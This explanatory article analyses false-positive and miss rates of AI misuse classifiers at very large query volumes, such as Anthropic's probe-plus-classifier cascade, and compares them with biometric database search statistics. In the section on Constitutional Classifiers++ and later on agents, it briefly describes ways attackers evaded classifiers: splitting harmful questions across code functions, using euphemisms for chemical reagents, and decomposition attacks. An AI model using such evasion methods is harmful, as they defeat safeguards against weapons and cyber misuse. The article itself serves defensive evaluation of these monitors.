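# Error rates of AI misuse classifiers at very large query volumes

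## How does a misuse classifier work, and what do its error rates measure?

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores how likely a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, is to involve prohibited use. AI companies use these classifiers to keep people from getting help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and a few other kinds of serious harm. Companies also train the models themselves to decline dangerous requests, and the classifier is a second layer for cases where that training fails. A classifier can mistakenly block an innocent question or let a harmful one through.

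On a service with very heavy traffic, a classifier with a seemingly negligible false positive rate still blocks many legitimate users, and an attacker can keep trying until the classifier misses one attempt. Biometric identification, in which a computer searches a large database of faces or fingerprints for one person, faced a similar problem earlier, and research in that field provides some of the arithmetic.

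Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, meaning it decided the request might be misuse, the system passed the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it, and told the user so. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a journalist reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

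### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A misuse classifier outputs a numerical score, which has no effect until someone sets a threshold for flagging. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which monitors give each message a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over several runs, and raise a flag as soon as the score reaches the threshold. Once the threshold is set, every request falls into one of four groups: flagged misuse, missed misuse, flagged harmless requests, and harmless requests that pass.

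Suppose a service receives a million requests, and 200 of them are misuse. These invented counts show the same classifier at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Misuse flagged | Misuse missed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 10 | 4,810 | 994,990 |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 640 | 999,160 |
| High | 100 | 100 | 100 | 999,700 |

Five rates come out of such a table. At the middle threshold they are:

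- Base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse: 200 in 1,000,000, or 0.02%. It is the same in every row, since it belongs to the traffic and not to the classifier.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 640 in 999,800, or about 0.064%.
- Miss rate, the share of harmful items that it does not flag: 40 in 200, or 20%. One minus the miss rate is the recall, here 80%.
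- Flag rate, the share of all traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 800 in 1,000,000, or 0.08%.
- Precision, the share of flags that are right: 160 in 800, or 20%.

The false positive rate is easily confused with precision. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. At the middle threshold, 640 of the 800 flags are wrong, so precision is 20%. Because there are nearly a million harmless requests, those 640 errors amount to a false positive rate of less than one in 1,500.

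Precision therefore depends on how common misuse is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, gives the formula. With π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity (another word for recall) and Sp for specificity (one minus the false positive rate),

precision = π · Se / (π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp)).

For the middle row, where π = 0.0002, the precision is 20%. On a test set in which half the items are harmful (π = 0.5), the same classifier at the same threshold has a precision of 99.9%. Pramod and colleagues leave out the F1 score, a common summary that combines precision with recall, because misuse is much rarer in real use than in a benchmark built to study it. They report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%. That works for comparing monitors, but a chat service with a 10% false positive rate would flag up to a hundred thousand harmless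 requests in every million.

In the table, lowering the threshold from high to low cuts the misses from 100 to 10 but raises the false flags from 100 to 4,810. Each extra catch adds an average of 9 false flags between the high and middle thresholds, and 139 between the middle and low ones. The numbers are made up, but we should expect this pattern, because the misuse still unflagged at the middle threshold looks the most like ordinary traffic.

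Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes making this trade through a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A better classifier can lower both error rates at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field. It describes automated evaluators that check the output of MagicSchool, an AI product for schools, for failures such as unsafe or badly pitched answers. At first only 0.6% of the flags were correct. After the team reworked the evaluators, 49% were correct and confirmed false flags fell by 99%. The evaluators still caught every egregious failure, though this was a small test with 12 to 79 cases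 per evaluator, all chosen to be unambiguous.

The term "false positive" has two meanings here. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines false positives as cases where the classifier fires on content outside its scope, but it also applies the term to blocked questions from legitimate biology users, even though Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology in scope. The flag on "What is protein?" was arguably correct under the stated definition, but it was plainly a mistake in the ordinary sense because the question was harmless. Measuring how much harmless use a deliberately broad filter blocks requires counting every harmless item it flags, whether or not the designers put that item in scope. The August update described in the post cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% through rewritten rules and a retrained classifier. That figure combines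 the effects of better discrimination and a narrower scope, without showing how much each contributed.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented system in production is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it and how it behaved on real traffic. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers generate artificial training examples from a "constitution", a written list of rules about allowed and forbidden content.

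*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the earlier version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers exploited this separation by splitting a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and having the model reassemble it, or by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that scored it without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. The new setup was harder to evade but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

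To reduce compute, they turned to a cascade, in which one classifier screens every exchange and a better one screens only those the first sends on. In their initial cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and sent on roughly a tenth of the traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total compute (1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/10)), so any large further saving had to come from that stage.

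A linear probe scores how harmful an exchange appears so far. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get the score. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

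The probe scores every token while the answer is still being written. A single flag blocks everything that follows, so one stray spike could cause a false positive that stops a long, harmless answer. The developers therefore average the score over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in operation. Their training labels apply to whole exchanges, so a naive training method would push the probe to give high scores even to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. Their method instead gives the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm. This allows the probe to give harmless openings low scores, and it heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

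In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's, with both expressed as log-odds. The sum includes the probe's score because averaging helps most when errors are independent, and the probe tends to err on different items than the external classifier does. On a set of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), the probe's scores agreed less closely with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

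In a cascade, a false positive by the probe uses a little extra computing time, and the user never notices it because the external classifier can overrule it. A miss by the probe is final because no later stage examines the exchange. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, so it passes on far more exchanges than necessary, and the cascade relies on the combined score to clear harmless users.

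Production figures support this. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally processes live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated. The system used about one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs on its own, and it resisted attacks better than any other version in the team's own tests.

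The 0.05% is a flag rate, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the proportion of queries refused. It includes correct refusals, and they do not say how many of the flagged exchanges were really attempts at misuse. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its summary for a general audience, Anthropic describes the same number as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. The false positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, if every flag was wrong, and would be about 0.025% if half were right. The flag rate does not limit precision, the share of flags that are correct, because the 500 flags per million queries could be nearly all mistakes or nearly all weapons queries.

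The 87% drop cited in the summary is measured from the 0.38% refusal rate reported for the original system in 2025. In the researchers' own side-by-side comparison, their rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. The final system refused slightly more than that cascade, its immediate predecessor, but it cost an eighth as much to run and resisted attacks better. Even these figures are not strictly comparable, because the systems guarded different models at different times.

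The same comparison shows how much a classifier's error rate depends on the traffic it is measured on. The researchers set the thresholds of the old design and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. On production traffic, the old design then refused 0.073%, almost twice the exchange classifier's 0.038%.

Anthropic has since extended the design beyond weapons of mass destruction. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier now also guards against harmful cyber use.

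### Per request, per session or per user

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That ceiling is 100 times the earlier 0.05% rate, which counts queries rather than sessions. Part of the gap is real, because the Fable classifiers cover many more topics and Anthropic tuned them cautiously. But part of it may come from the difference in units, since a session can contain many queries.

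Even if a classifier's error rate per request stays the same, the chance of at least one false flag can grow large as requests accumulate. Suppose each harmless request has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false flag in n harmless requests is then 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ. This is 0.5% for a session of 10 requests and 4.9% for a session of 100, which is plausible for a coding agent that calls the model repeatedly. For a user who sends 1,000 requests over some months, it is 39%.

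Real flags are not independent, though, because they cluster on certain topics and therefore on certain people. The Opus 5 system card gives an example from FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard science and engineering tasks that an AI agent attempts several times each. The classifiers on Opus 5 flagged 5% of the calls to the model, and the flagged calls came from 4% of the trials. Those on Fable 5 flagged 42% of the calls, which came from 26% of the trials. If each call had an independent 42% chance of being flagged, almost every trial with more than a few calls would contain a flag. Instead, roughly three in four trials had none, and the rest had many. Both Fable 5 figures are correct, but a computational biologist could not use either to predict how often their own calls would be flagged.

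Another Anthropic estimate, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), also shows that the average rate across all traffic can be far lower than the rate for the organisations most affected. The company expected a restriction on help with AI development, since revised after protests, to affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations." If those organisations sent only an average share of the traffic, the restriction would have affected about 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than an average share, which would lower the figure, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

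With agents, the unit of counting also affects the misses. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into sub-requests that are each innocuous, so counting by request may find no misuse in a conversation that is harmful as a whole. Pramod and colleagues also consider when the flag comes. In one of their examples, at message 25 of a long run, an agent commits to sending a phishing email. It collects the passwords that come back and mails them to the attacker at message 68. Most evaluations would count a flag at message 71 as a catch, although the attacker already has the passwords. Pramod and colleagues therefore give credit only for a first flag that falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. Given one harmful decomposition run and one harmless one, their best monitors scored the harmful run higher about 95% of the time, but all the monitors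 did poorly at flagging inside that window.

### Biometric search

Biometric systems also make decisions by comparing a score with a threshold. In a one-to-one comparison, the system checks whether two samples come from the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares one sample with a gallery, the set of enrolled people, and returns those who score above the threshold.

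In face recognition, one-to-one comparisons and gallery searches have different false positive measures. The false match rate (FMR) is the chance that one comparison of two different people scores above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one match above the threshold. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, explains how the two are related. Most search algorithms run a one-to-one comparison against everyone in the gallery, and the search returns no match only if every comparison stays below the threshold. For these algorithms, the FPIR grows with the size of the gallery, although a significant minority of algorithms work differently. The number of false positives also grows with the number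 of searches.

Face recognition search is a useful comparison because it and misuse classifiers both screen very many items for a rare target. Even a tiny error rate therefore produces many errors, and whether a given hit is right depends heavily on how rare the target is. The number of requests corresponds exactly to the number of searches, but nothing corresponds directly to the gallery, the set of photographs that each search is compared against. A classifier scores each request against one learned boundary, so a harmless request is no more likely to be flagged on a busy day than on a quiet one, although the total number of flags rises. The closest equivalent to a gallery is a long answer or session that is checked many times, since any one check can cause the whole to be flagged. The right answer is also less clear-cut for misuse, because whether a question about virology is harmful can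 depend on who is asking and why, whereas two photographs either show the same person or do not.

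## How do false matches grow with the size of a biometric database?

Every person in a gallery is another chance of a false match. Suppose a system searches for someone who is not among the N people enrolled, and compares the new photo with each enrolled photo in turn. One comparison scores above the threshold with probability FMR, and stays below it with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them stay below the threshold with probability (1 − FMR)^N. In every other case the search returns at least one wrong person, so

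FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

NIST calls this the binomial model. It has the same form as the chance of at least one false flag in a session of n harmless requests.

When FMR is far below 1/N, the formula simplifies to FPIR ≈ N × FMR. The product N × FMR is the average number of false matches per search. When false matches are rare, almost no search has more than one, so this average nearly equals the share of searches with at least one. As N × FMR approaches 1, more searches have several false matches and the product overstates the FPIR. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), with 20,000 gallery entries and an FMR of one in 100,000, the product is 0.20 and the exact value is 0.18.

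With an FMR of one in a million, the two formulas give:

| People in the gallery | N × FMR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

In the last row, a search for someone who is not enrolled returns ten false matches on average. Keeping the FPIR at 1% with ten million people enrolled requires an FMR of 1 − 0.99^(1/10,000,000), or about one in a billion.

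Some face recognition algorithms are already that accurate on good photos. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports NIST tests that ran 331,201 searches of a 12-million-person gallery for people who were not in it. An algorithm that compares every pair would make almost 4 trillion comparisons. An FPIR of 0.25% means about 828 false positives, which implies an FMR of about one in 5 billion. Tests of one-to-one comparison usually measure only much higher FMRs. At a NIST conference in 2025, the face recognition company ROC argued that these tests should move from one in a million to one in 10 million or 100 million, though this takes far more data. Even an FMR of one in 100 million would give an FPIR of 11% in a gallery of 12 million.

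### Gallery size and search volume

The expected number of false positives is the FPIR multiplied by the number of searches for people who are not in the gallery. Enrolling more people raises the FPIR, while running more searches raises only the number of false positives.

Suppose a stadium checks 50,000 spectators against a watchlist of 10,000 people, with an FMR of one in a million, and none of the spectators is on the list. The FPIR is about 1%, so the system wrongly matches about 500 of them. Doubling the crowd to 100,000 raises the number of false matches to about 1,000, but each spectator's risk stays at about 1%. Doubling the watchlist to 20,000 instead produces about 990 false matches among the original 50,000 spectators and raises each one's risk to about 2%. Growing traffic on an AI service resembles the larger crowd, in that it increases the number of false alarms but not the risk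 for each query.

The share of searches for people who are not enrolled in the database matters as much as the total number of searches. NIST contrasts a stadium watchlist, which gets tens of thousands of searches a day, almost all for people who are not on the list, with an aircraft boarding gate, where almost every passenger is enrolled. If one of 300 passengers is not enrolled, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1% gives an expected 0.01 false positives from unenrolled passengers per flight.

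NIST could not calculate an FPIR for its 2015 video test because it did not know how many people appeared in the footage, so it reported the number of false positives instead (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025, *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*). On about 133 hours of video from a sports arena, with a gallery of 480 people and false positives held at 200, the best algorithm of 2015 missed 24% of the enrolled people and the best of 2024 missed 3%. The 200 false positives amount to about one every 40 minutes. That rate is useful for planning staff, but nobody can convert it into a risk per person without knowing how many people walked past the cameras.

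### Searching a whole database for duplicates

Some agencies also search a database against itself to find people enrolled twice. Grother and Ngan (2014), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms*, mention duplicate detection for passports, visas and driving licences. A database of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which grows with the square of N. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, so a false match rate of one in a million produces about 500,000 false matches. With ten million people, the same rate produces about 50 million.

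The square appears because a database of N people needs N searches, and each search has about N chances to produce a false match. Each false pair involves two people, so people in the million-person database belong to one false pair on average. Under the binomial model, 63% of people belong to at least one, the same figure as the FPIR in the table above.

For a database of a million people to produce fewer than one false pair on average, the FMR would have to be below two in a trillion. Even the rate of one in 5 billion implied by the 2021 test would produce about 15,000 false pairs in a database of 12 million. Checking each applicant on arrival spreads the comparisons over years but does not reduce their total, and each new applicant has a higher chance of a false match than the one before.

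Searching even a small collection against itself takes many comparisons. In its iris recognition results, NIST (2026) describes searching 5,078 iris images from twins against one another, which produced more than 25 million scores, counting each pair in both directions.

### What larger galleries and stricter thresholds cost in misses

NIST has been testing face searches among about 12 million people for years. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells these systems, still describes a gallery of 12 million as NIST's largest.

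Misses grow much more slowly than false matches. In the 2021 tests with good portrait photos, the best algorithms ranked the right person first in all but about 0.1% of searches, even with 12 million people enrolled. Grother and colleagues compared galleries of 640,000 to 12 million people with the FPIR held at 1%. For every algorithm, this nearly nineteenfold growth added considerably fewer misses than up to 18 years of facial ageing did.

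*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that helps explain the difference. As a gallery grows, the highest scores from strangers rise, while the scores of true matches stay about the same. A true match loses first place only when a stranger scores higher. One study it cites, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, found that the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. Each doubling of the gallery therefore reduced accuracy by about the same small amount, whereas under the binomial model each doubling roughly doubles a low FPIR.

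These low miss rates apply when the system returns its best candidate whatever the score. Limiting false positives requires a threshold, and some true matches then fall below it despite ranking first. In the 2021 tests, with the FPIR held at one in 1,000, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and all the others missed more than 8%. For the best two, the miss rate stayed fairly flat as the FPIR was lowered to about one in 400, then rose steeply as it was lowered further.

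The steep rise comes from an overlap between the weakest true matches and the strongest false ones. Old or poor photos lower the scores of true matches, while twins and other lookalikes score very high. Some apparent false matches are actually correct, because the database contains the same person under two identities. Miss rates have fallen a great deal since then, but Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, still found that the error curve for mugshots "hits a wall" where high-scoring strangers mix with true matches. Grother suggested twins as a possible cause.

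Newer figures for the whole trade-off come from Britain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the search software in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for enrolled people and 3,914 for people who were not enrolled, against a gallery of about 180,000 images:

| Threshold | Enrolled people missed | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
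| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes most of the false positives and increases the miss rate by 0.8 percentage points. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 removes the last 0.2 points of false positives and increases the miss rate by 5.5 points.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the error rates for a larger gallery. Under the binomial model, making a gallery k times as large raises its FPIR from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k. If this police gallery grew tenfold and the threshold stayed at 0.80, the FPIR would rise from 2.7% to about 24%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would bring it back to about 2%, but the system would then miss at least 2.6% of enrolled people instead of 1.0%. These figures are only an extrapolation, and the test photos were mostly of good quality.

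A stricter threshold adds more misses when the biometric is worse at telling people apart. For one iris recognition algorithm with 500,000 people enrolled, NIST reports that lowering the FPIR from 1% to 0.1% raised the miss rate from 0.51% to 0.61% when the system used both eyes, and from 1.2% to 11.3% when it used one. Fingerprints also separate people well. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that Idemia's system had a miss rate of 0.03% at an FPIR of 0.1% or lower, against 1.6 million images. The face algorithms of 2021 missed at least 3% at the same FPIR, although their gallery was several times larger and they are now five years old.

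### Where the binomial model fails

The formula describes a system that scores each pair of photos separately. Some developers adjust the scores after comparing the photo with the whole gallery, a step called normalisation. In NIST's illustration, normalisation raises the best candidate's score from 9.81 to 10 and lowers the next two from 6.63 and 6.02 to 5.03 and 4.82. The same two photos can therefore get different scores in different galleries. Other developers arrange the gallery in a graph or index so that the system can search it without comparing the photo with every photo in it.

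For some of these algorithms the FPIR barely depends on N. NIST explains that they stabilise the upper tail of the scores for non-matching people, so a larger gallery does not push more of those scores over the threshold. An operator can then enrol more people without raising the threshold. But the algorithms will probably still miss more true matches as the gallery grows. If they stabilise the tail by lowering scores, weak true matches will fall below the threshold, much as they would if the operator raised it. Deleting a person from an index structure may also not be simple. NIST recommends testing such search systems directly instead of predicting their errors from one-to-one results.

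Even when a system does compare every pair, the comparisons are not independent, because all N use the same search photo. If that photo is blurred or the face resembles many others, several strangers may score high in the same search. Multiple photos of one person in the gallery have a similar effect, and the 180,000 images in the British test came from about 116,000 people.

When false matches cluster, the average number per search is still N × FMR, but fewer searches return any. With an FMR of one in a million and a million people enrolled, the average is one false match per search. If the comparisons are independent, the FPIR, the share of searches that return at least one false match, is 63%. If instead a tenth of the searches returned ten false matches each and the rest returned none, the average would still be one, but the FPIR would be 10%. N × FMR is therefore an upper limit on the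 FPIR for a system that compares each search with every enrolled record, even when the comparisons are not independent.

This limit holds only if the FMR is the average for the photos and people involved. An FMR measured on other photos can be too low, particularly because false match rates differ between demographic groups. Identical twins can also cause false matches. One pair among the National Physical Laboratory's volunteers scored against each other in the range typical of two photos of the same person, and the laboratory left these comparisons out of its analysis of searches for people not in the gallery. A gallery that covers more of the population is more likely to contain the twin of the person being searched for, and a threshold high enough to exclude the twin would also exclude many true matches.

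### Deciding whether the person is in the gallery at all

Police investigators often search without a threshold, and the system then returns its best candidate even if the right person was never enrolled. In a larger gallery, that candidate is likely to be a closer lookalike. To test how this affects witnesses, Argueta and colleagues took the top-ranked wrong person from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images and put each one into a photo lineup with the same five other faces. Participants were more likely to pick the wrong person, and more confident when they did, if the image came from a larger gallery. The experiment used only eight suspects, all African-American men, but it suggests that larger galleries make false matches more convincing as well as more frequent.

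The obvious safeguard is to reject any candidate who scores below a threshold, but the right threshold changes with the photo and the gallery, so researchers have looked for other signs that the person is absent. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, use the other enrolled photos of the top-ranked person. Those photos should also rank near the top if the match is right, but much lower if it rests on a chance resemblance, such as a similar beard or similar lighting. The researchers trained a small neural network to decide whether the person is in the gallery from the ranks of three additional photos.

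In a preliminary check on mugshots of white women, when another photo of the top candidate ranked second, the person searched for was in the gallery about 85% of the time. But the researchers ran every search twice, once with the person enrolled and once without, so half the searches were for enrolled people. If only one search in 1,000 were for an enrolled person, the same result would mean the person was in the gallery only about 0.6% of the time. The method also needs at least four photos of the candidate. Bhatta and colleagues cite a NIST evaluation with 30.2 million photos of 14.4 million people, or about two each, so many people in such a gallery would have too few.

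Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, need only one photo per person. They run each search through ten separately trained face matchers, and treat the person as enrolled only if all ten rank the same identity first. They compared this rule with one fixed threshold, set on good photos, and with an ideal threshold reset for each condition. Nobody could use the ideal threshold in practice, because setting it requires knowing the right answers. With 12,500 people enrolled, the results were:

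| Method | Good photos: enrolled people accepted | Good photos: absent people accepted | Very low resolution: enrolled people accepted | Very low resolution: absent people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Ideal threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% | 64.1% | 34.6% |
| Agreement of ten matchers | 100% | 6.1% | 33.2% | 1.6% |

On good photos the thresholds are clearly better than agreement, which accepts 6.1% of people who aren't in the database. At that rate, the stadium's 50,000 spectators would produce about 3,000 false matches. At very low resolution the fixed threshold rejects almost everyone, while agreement still finds a third of the enrolled people with few false matches. When agreement accepts an enrolled person, it also names the right one at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold on the worst photos.

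Part of the gap between agreement and the ideal threshold comes from how the researchers set the threshold. They chose the point where the two error rates were equal, which at very low resolution means accepting about a third of absent people. When they set it for the highest overall accuracy instead, it accepted 45.7% of enrolled people and 11.4% of absent ones, and its accuracy was 67.1%, slightly above agreement's 65.8%. Agreement's more practical advantage is that it needs no adjustment for image quality.

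Image quality mattered far more than gallery size in these experiments. As the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 people, the ideal threshold for good photos moved only from 0.472 to 0.495. In the largest gallery, going from good photos to the worst ones lowered it from 0.495 to 0.322. But the study covered only a narrow, fivefold range of gallery sizes, and NIST's 12 million people are roughly a thousand times as many as its largest gallery held.

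The effect of a larger gallery on the agreement rule is especially hard to predict. With good photos, the rule accepted a match for 8.3% of people who were not enrolled when the gallery held 2,500 people, but only 6.1% when it held 12,500, probably because the matchers had more strangers to disagree about. In a gallery of millions, though, all ten matchers could rank the same very close lookalike first. Such a shared mistake is more likely because the matchers had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Pangelinan and colleagues leave open whether their method would keep its low rate of false matches at that scale.

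## How many false flags do billions of requests produce, and how many flags are right?

At 2.5 billion requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.05% produces 1.25 million false flags a day. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article, reports that ChatGPT had passed that volume by mid-2025 and had over 700 million weekly users. The 0.05% rate is the upper limit for the weapons classifiers of a different company, Anthropic, so the 1.25 million only indicates scale.

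Traffic has grown since then. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). If "active" still means weekly, and the average user still sends about 3.6 messages a day, users send 4.3 billion messages a day, which produce 2.1 million false flags. The average may have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, but also that 200 million users joined in two months, and newcomers send fewer.

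Google counts its business traffic in tokens instead. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, which other companies' software uses. That is about 46 trillion a day. If requests averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 46 billion requests a day and, at a false-flag rate of 0.05%, 23 million false flags. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, which is plausible for coding agents that send a long history with every call, there would be 460 million requests and 230,000 false flags a day.

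As with biometric searches, at the same error rate, more requests produce more errors. Google's API traffic grew by 40% in three months. At that pace, a company would have to cut its false positive rate by 29% every quarter, or by about 74% in a year, to keep its daily number of false flags constant.

### Many checks on one conversation

On an AI service, checking one item more times has the same effect as searching a larger gallery. A company may run a separate classifier for each policy, check every turn of a conversation, and check each answer several times while the model is still writing it. For example, the exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* scores the user's prompt by itself, then scores the exchange again as each batch of tokens arrives.

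A ten-turn conversation involves 100 checks if two classifiers each score every prompt once and every answer in four parts. If each check has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the conversation has a 4.9% chance of at least one, the same as a session of 100 requests. Lowering that chance to 0.05% would require a false positive rate of about one in 200,000 for each check.

Anthropic's published 0.05% is a share of queries, so it already accounts for the repeated checks within an answer, but not for how the chance of a flag increases over the turns of a conversation.

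Real checks are not independent, because they process much of the same text. For example, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, sent 2,332 artificial messages and conversations, about half of them harmful, to Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens text for scams, bullying and similar harms. Tuzhykov ran the whole test three times. In the first run the service made 123 errors, most of them misses. Only 74 cases got different decisions in different runs, so at least 49 of the 123 errors occurred all three times. If errors had occurred at random at the same rates, fewer than one case would have gone wrong all three times.

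So a second check of the same text mostly repeats the first result. Successive parts of an answer differ more, and separate turns differ more still, so the true figure for the 100-check conversation is between 0.05% and 4.9%.

Longer items can also be harder to judge, regardless of the number of checks. Tuteliq Detect wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless conversations and 1.0% of harmless single messages. More checks per conversation probably don't explain the difference, because the service received each conversation as one block of text. It also missed 12.3% of harmful conversations, compared with 7.3% of harmful single messages, and more checks should have reduced the misses.

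Adding a policy is the closest match to enrolling more people, because each new prohibited topic has its own set of harmless requests that resemble it, such as vaccine research for biological weapons or routine security testing for cyberattacks. Two classifiers with false positive rates of 0.05% each together wrongly flag 0.1% of requests if their errors fall on different requests, and 0.05% if they fall on the same ones. For biology and cybersecurity the total is probably near 0.1%, since few requests resemble both. A company that wants to hold the total at 0.05% has to raise the thresholds, and the classifiers will then miss more misuse.

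### How many flags are right

Suppose a service receives a billion requests, and one in a million is harmful. The classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. It then flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and about 500,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of the roughly 500,950 flags are right, a precision of about 0.19%, or one in 527.

Such a flag is still informative. It raises the chance that a request is harmful from one in a million to one in 527, about a 1,900-fold increase, but the chance remains low because harmful requests are so rare.

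When misuse is rare, the precision formula simplifies to a ratio:

right flags / false flags ≈ base rate × recall / false positive rate.

Half of the flags are right when the false positive rate equals the base rate times the recall. In this example, that would require a false positive rate of 0.95 in a million, more than 500 times lower than the classifier's 0.05%. Raising recall to 100% would add only 50 correct flags and increase precision from 0.19% to 0.20%. Halving the false positive rate would double precision.

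The base rate matters as much as the false positive rate, and the company does not control it. With the same classifier and a billion requests:

| Base rate | Right flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 499,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,000 | 499,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 499,995 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 0.19% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 95 | 500,000 | 0.019% |

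A measured flag rate can rule out the high misuse rates at the top of this table, but not the low ones at the bottom. Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. If they caught 95% of the misuse, then misuse made up at most one query in 1,900, but it could also have been one in ten million.

### Axelsson on intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

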